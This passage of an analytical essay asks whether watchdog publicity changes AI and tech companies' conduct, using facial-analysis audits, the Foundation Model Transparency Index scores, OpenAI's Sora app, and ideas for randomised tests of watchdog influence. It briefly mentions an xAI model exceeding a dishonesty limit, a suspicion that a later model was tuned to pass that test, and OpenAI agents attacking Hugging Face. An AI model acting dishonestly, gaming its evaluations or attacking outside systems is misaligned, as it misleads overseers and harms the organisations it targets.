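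*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the same photographs. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. Amazon's system misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%.

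This looks like strong evidence that naming the companies mattered, because the two unnamed companies, Amazon and Kairos, were about as inaccurate in 2018 as the named ones had been a year earlier. But Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for either company, so they couldn't tell whether those systems had been improving too. Five companies is also a small sample, and the named companies knew which test they had failed, so they may have improved more on that test than in ordinary use.

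Amazon disputed the results, saying the researchers had tested an outdated version and that guessing someone's gender was different from identifying them. In June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd led to protests across the United States, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon paused police use of its system, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police without a federal law governing it. The audit had given critics a strong argument, but the companies made these larger concessions only when the protests turned police technology into a national issue.

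### Three rounds of the transparency index

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere launched *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) to encourage AI companies to share more information and to track whether they did. It awards a company one point for each of 100 things it discloses, such as the computing power it used to train its main model. The researchers have graded six companies in all three rounds:

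| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies graded | 37 | 58 | 41 |

The first two rounds are easier to compare because they used the same 100 questions. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) concluded that the Index had probably contributed to the 21-point rise. But the researchers had searched for public information themselves in 2023, whereas in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. This new information added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the rise.

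Some of the gains also required no change in a company's conduct. Scores for disclosing how companies treat the people who prepare training data rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies said they didn't use outside workers for this.

The 2024 round allows a rough version of Raji and Buolamwini's comparison. If low grades in 2023 had pushed companies to become more open, the companies graded that year should have scored well above those graded for the first time in 2024. They were ahead by only one point. The newcomers may have learned from the first round too, and more of them released their models openly, which tends to go with higher scores. Still, a simpler explanation fits better, which is that companies disclosed more because the researchers sent them precise questions and were going to publish the answers.

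The Index also has that effect, but only on companies willing to take part. Five of the 19 companies the researchers approached in 2024 did not submit a report. Some of those that submitted one said their customers had asked for the information.

In 2025 the average fell to 41, close to where it had started. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine of the 100 questions unchanged and made some of the others harder. For instance, a company could no longer earn a point by saying vaguely that its model was capable of "text generation", and had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

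The group of companies had changed as well, and two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14. Among the nine companies graded in both years, the average fell from about 55 to 49, so roughly two-thirds of the drop in the overall average came from grading different companies. Only seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025, half as many as the year before, and the reports researchers compiled for the others scored about half as high as the companies' own.

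Some companies became more secretive. OpenAI named Microsoft as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped saying how much data it had used. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, though it had published one for Llama 2.

Wan and colleagues link this retreat to AI's change from a research field into a commercial market. Companies that publish details of their training data may help the copyright holders who are suing them, and many treat their computing power as a competitive advantage. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying that the information was proprietary. An annual score apparently couldn't outweigh those pressures, even for companies that had taken part before.

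IBM, by contrast, scored 95, the highest mark in the Index's history. The top three companies (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to other businesses, which want to know what risks they are taking on. The largest American developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these developers want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from an excellent one.

The Index may have had a clearer effect on one safety issue, whether companies disclose how they protect their models from theft. Eight of the 13 companies graded in 2025 described their measures. A year earlier, Wang and colleagues had found no public evidence of such measures from 11 of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues say the Index led some companies to disclose their measures.

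### OpenAI's reversal on Sora

OpenAI launched its Sora app, for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, on 30 September 2025. Users quickly filled it with videos of famous characters and people. Within days, after complaints from rights holders, Sam Altman promised them more control over how people could use their characters. In mid-October OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. at the request of his estate. On 20 October it issued a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. OpenAI expressed regret that the app had copied people's voices and likenesses without their consent, and said it had strengthened its protections against this.

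Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, went further in November and demanded that OpenAI withdraw the app altogether. It argued that realistic fake videos endangered democracy as well as the people they depicted, but OpenAI kept the app running.

OpenAI had good reasons to treat the two demands differently. It could satisfy the actors by tightening a filter, while Public Citizen asked it to give up a product. The actors and studios could also sue, and OpenAI wanted their business, which in December included a deal with Disney to license characters for use in Sora. Most people whose faces might appear in a fake video had no union or agency to negotiate for them, much like the workers in places where OSHA's press releases had no effect.

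In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the app after all. News reports mostly blamed the cost of running it and the company's growing focus on products for businesses. The closure should therefore not be counted as a victory for Public Citizen, even though it matched what the group had asked for.

### What carries over to frontier AI

OSHA's press releases described violations that government inspectors had already found and penalized. Employers who read about them had reason to fear both an inspection and a bad headline. In AI, a watchdog usually publishes its allegation before any official has confirmed it. California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53 but has yet to announce one, and his office doesn't routinely inspect developers. An AI company that sees a competitor accused therefore has less reason to worry than those employers did. A first fine under SB 53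 would probably make later accusations more effective.

The face-analysis companies had to improve an error rate that anyone with the photographs could measure again. Few safety promises can be checked this way, but xAI's limit on dishonesty was an exception. After the press reported that one model had exceeded the limit, a later model appears to have scored just within it. This could mean that exposure worked or that xAI had learned to pass its own test. xAI was also free to drop the limit, and did so in 2026. IBM and Microsoft could not have dropped their test, because outside researchers had chosen it.

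Whether exposure changes a company's behavior also depends on how much the change would cost. A company can fix a biased classifier or rewrite an exit agreement without losing much, and a more accurate classifier is easier to sell. But an AI company that delays a powerful model may lose customers to a competitor. None of the studies here shows that publicity can get a company to accept that kind of loss.

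Frontier developers may be more exposed in one respect, because they compete fiercely for a small number of skilled researchers, who have plenty of bargaining power even without a union. Staff unhappiness probably helped end OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements in 2024. If Johnson's explanation applies here, watchdogs will have the most influence when they tell employees something new that those employees care about.

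### Telling a watchdog's influence from everything else

Timing is the easiest evidence to check, but it is often misleading. OpenAI's revised whistleblowing policy followed AIWI's recommendations but also coincided with SB 53. The details of a change can be better evidence. If a company adopts an unusual measure that no law requires and no competitor has adopted, the group that requested it probably had some influence.

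In February 2026, The Midas Project complained about an ambiguous passage in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI isn't known to have rewritten the framework over the next five months, but it began doing so within weeks of its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. This timing makes the attack look like the main cause of the rewrite. The complaint may still have affected what OpenAI decided to change, and OpenAI's drafts might show whether it did.

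Comparing companies can help rule out other explanations. If every developer makes the same change at once, a new law or competition is the more likely cause, but if only the company that a watchdog named makes the change, the watchdog's criticism is a more plausible cause. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company publishing a safety framework after criticism would be stronger evidence that criticism works than a large company publishing one that the law required.

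Comparing named companies with unnamed ones can also make watchdogs look less effective than they are. Johnson found that publicity about one employer changed the behaviour of others nearby. If the same thing happens in AI, the unnamed companies will improve too, and the difference between the two groups will shrink.

A watchdog could run a better test itself. Suppose it found 60 missing disclosures across six companies. It could publicise 30 chosen at random, wait six months, and count how many in each half the companies had fixed before raising the other 30. Because the choice was random, lawsuits, incidents and new laws should affect both halves about equally. Companies might fix everything once they noticed the campaign, which would hide some of the effect. The watchdog would also have to keep quiet about half of its findings for six months, which would do little harm for something like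 a missing date in a system card but would be hard to justify for anything dangerous.

Researchers can also ask the people who made the decision. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Kogen of an index that ranked technology companies on privacy and free expression. Kogen read the index's internal documents and interviewed stakeholders, including representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. Company staff may flatter an interviewer or protect their employer, so emails written when the decision was made would be better evidence. Some such emails from OpenAI may eventually come out in court.
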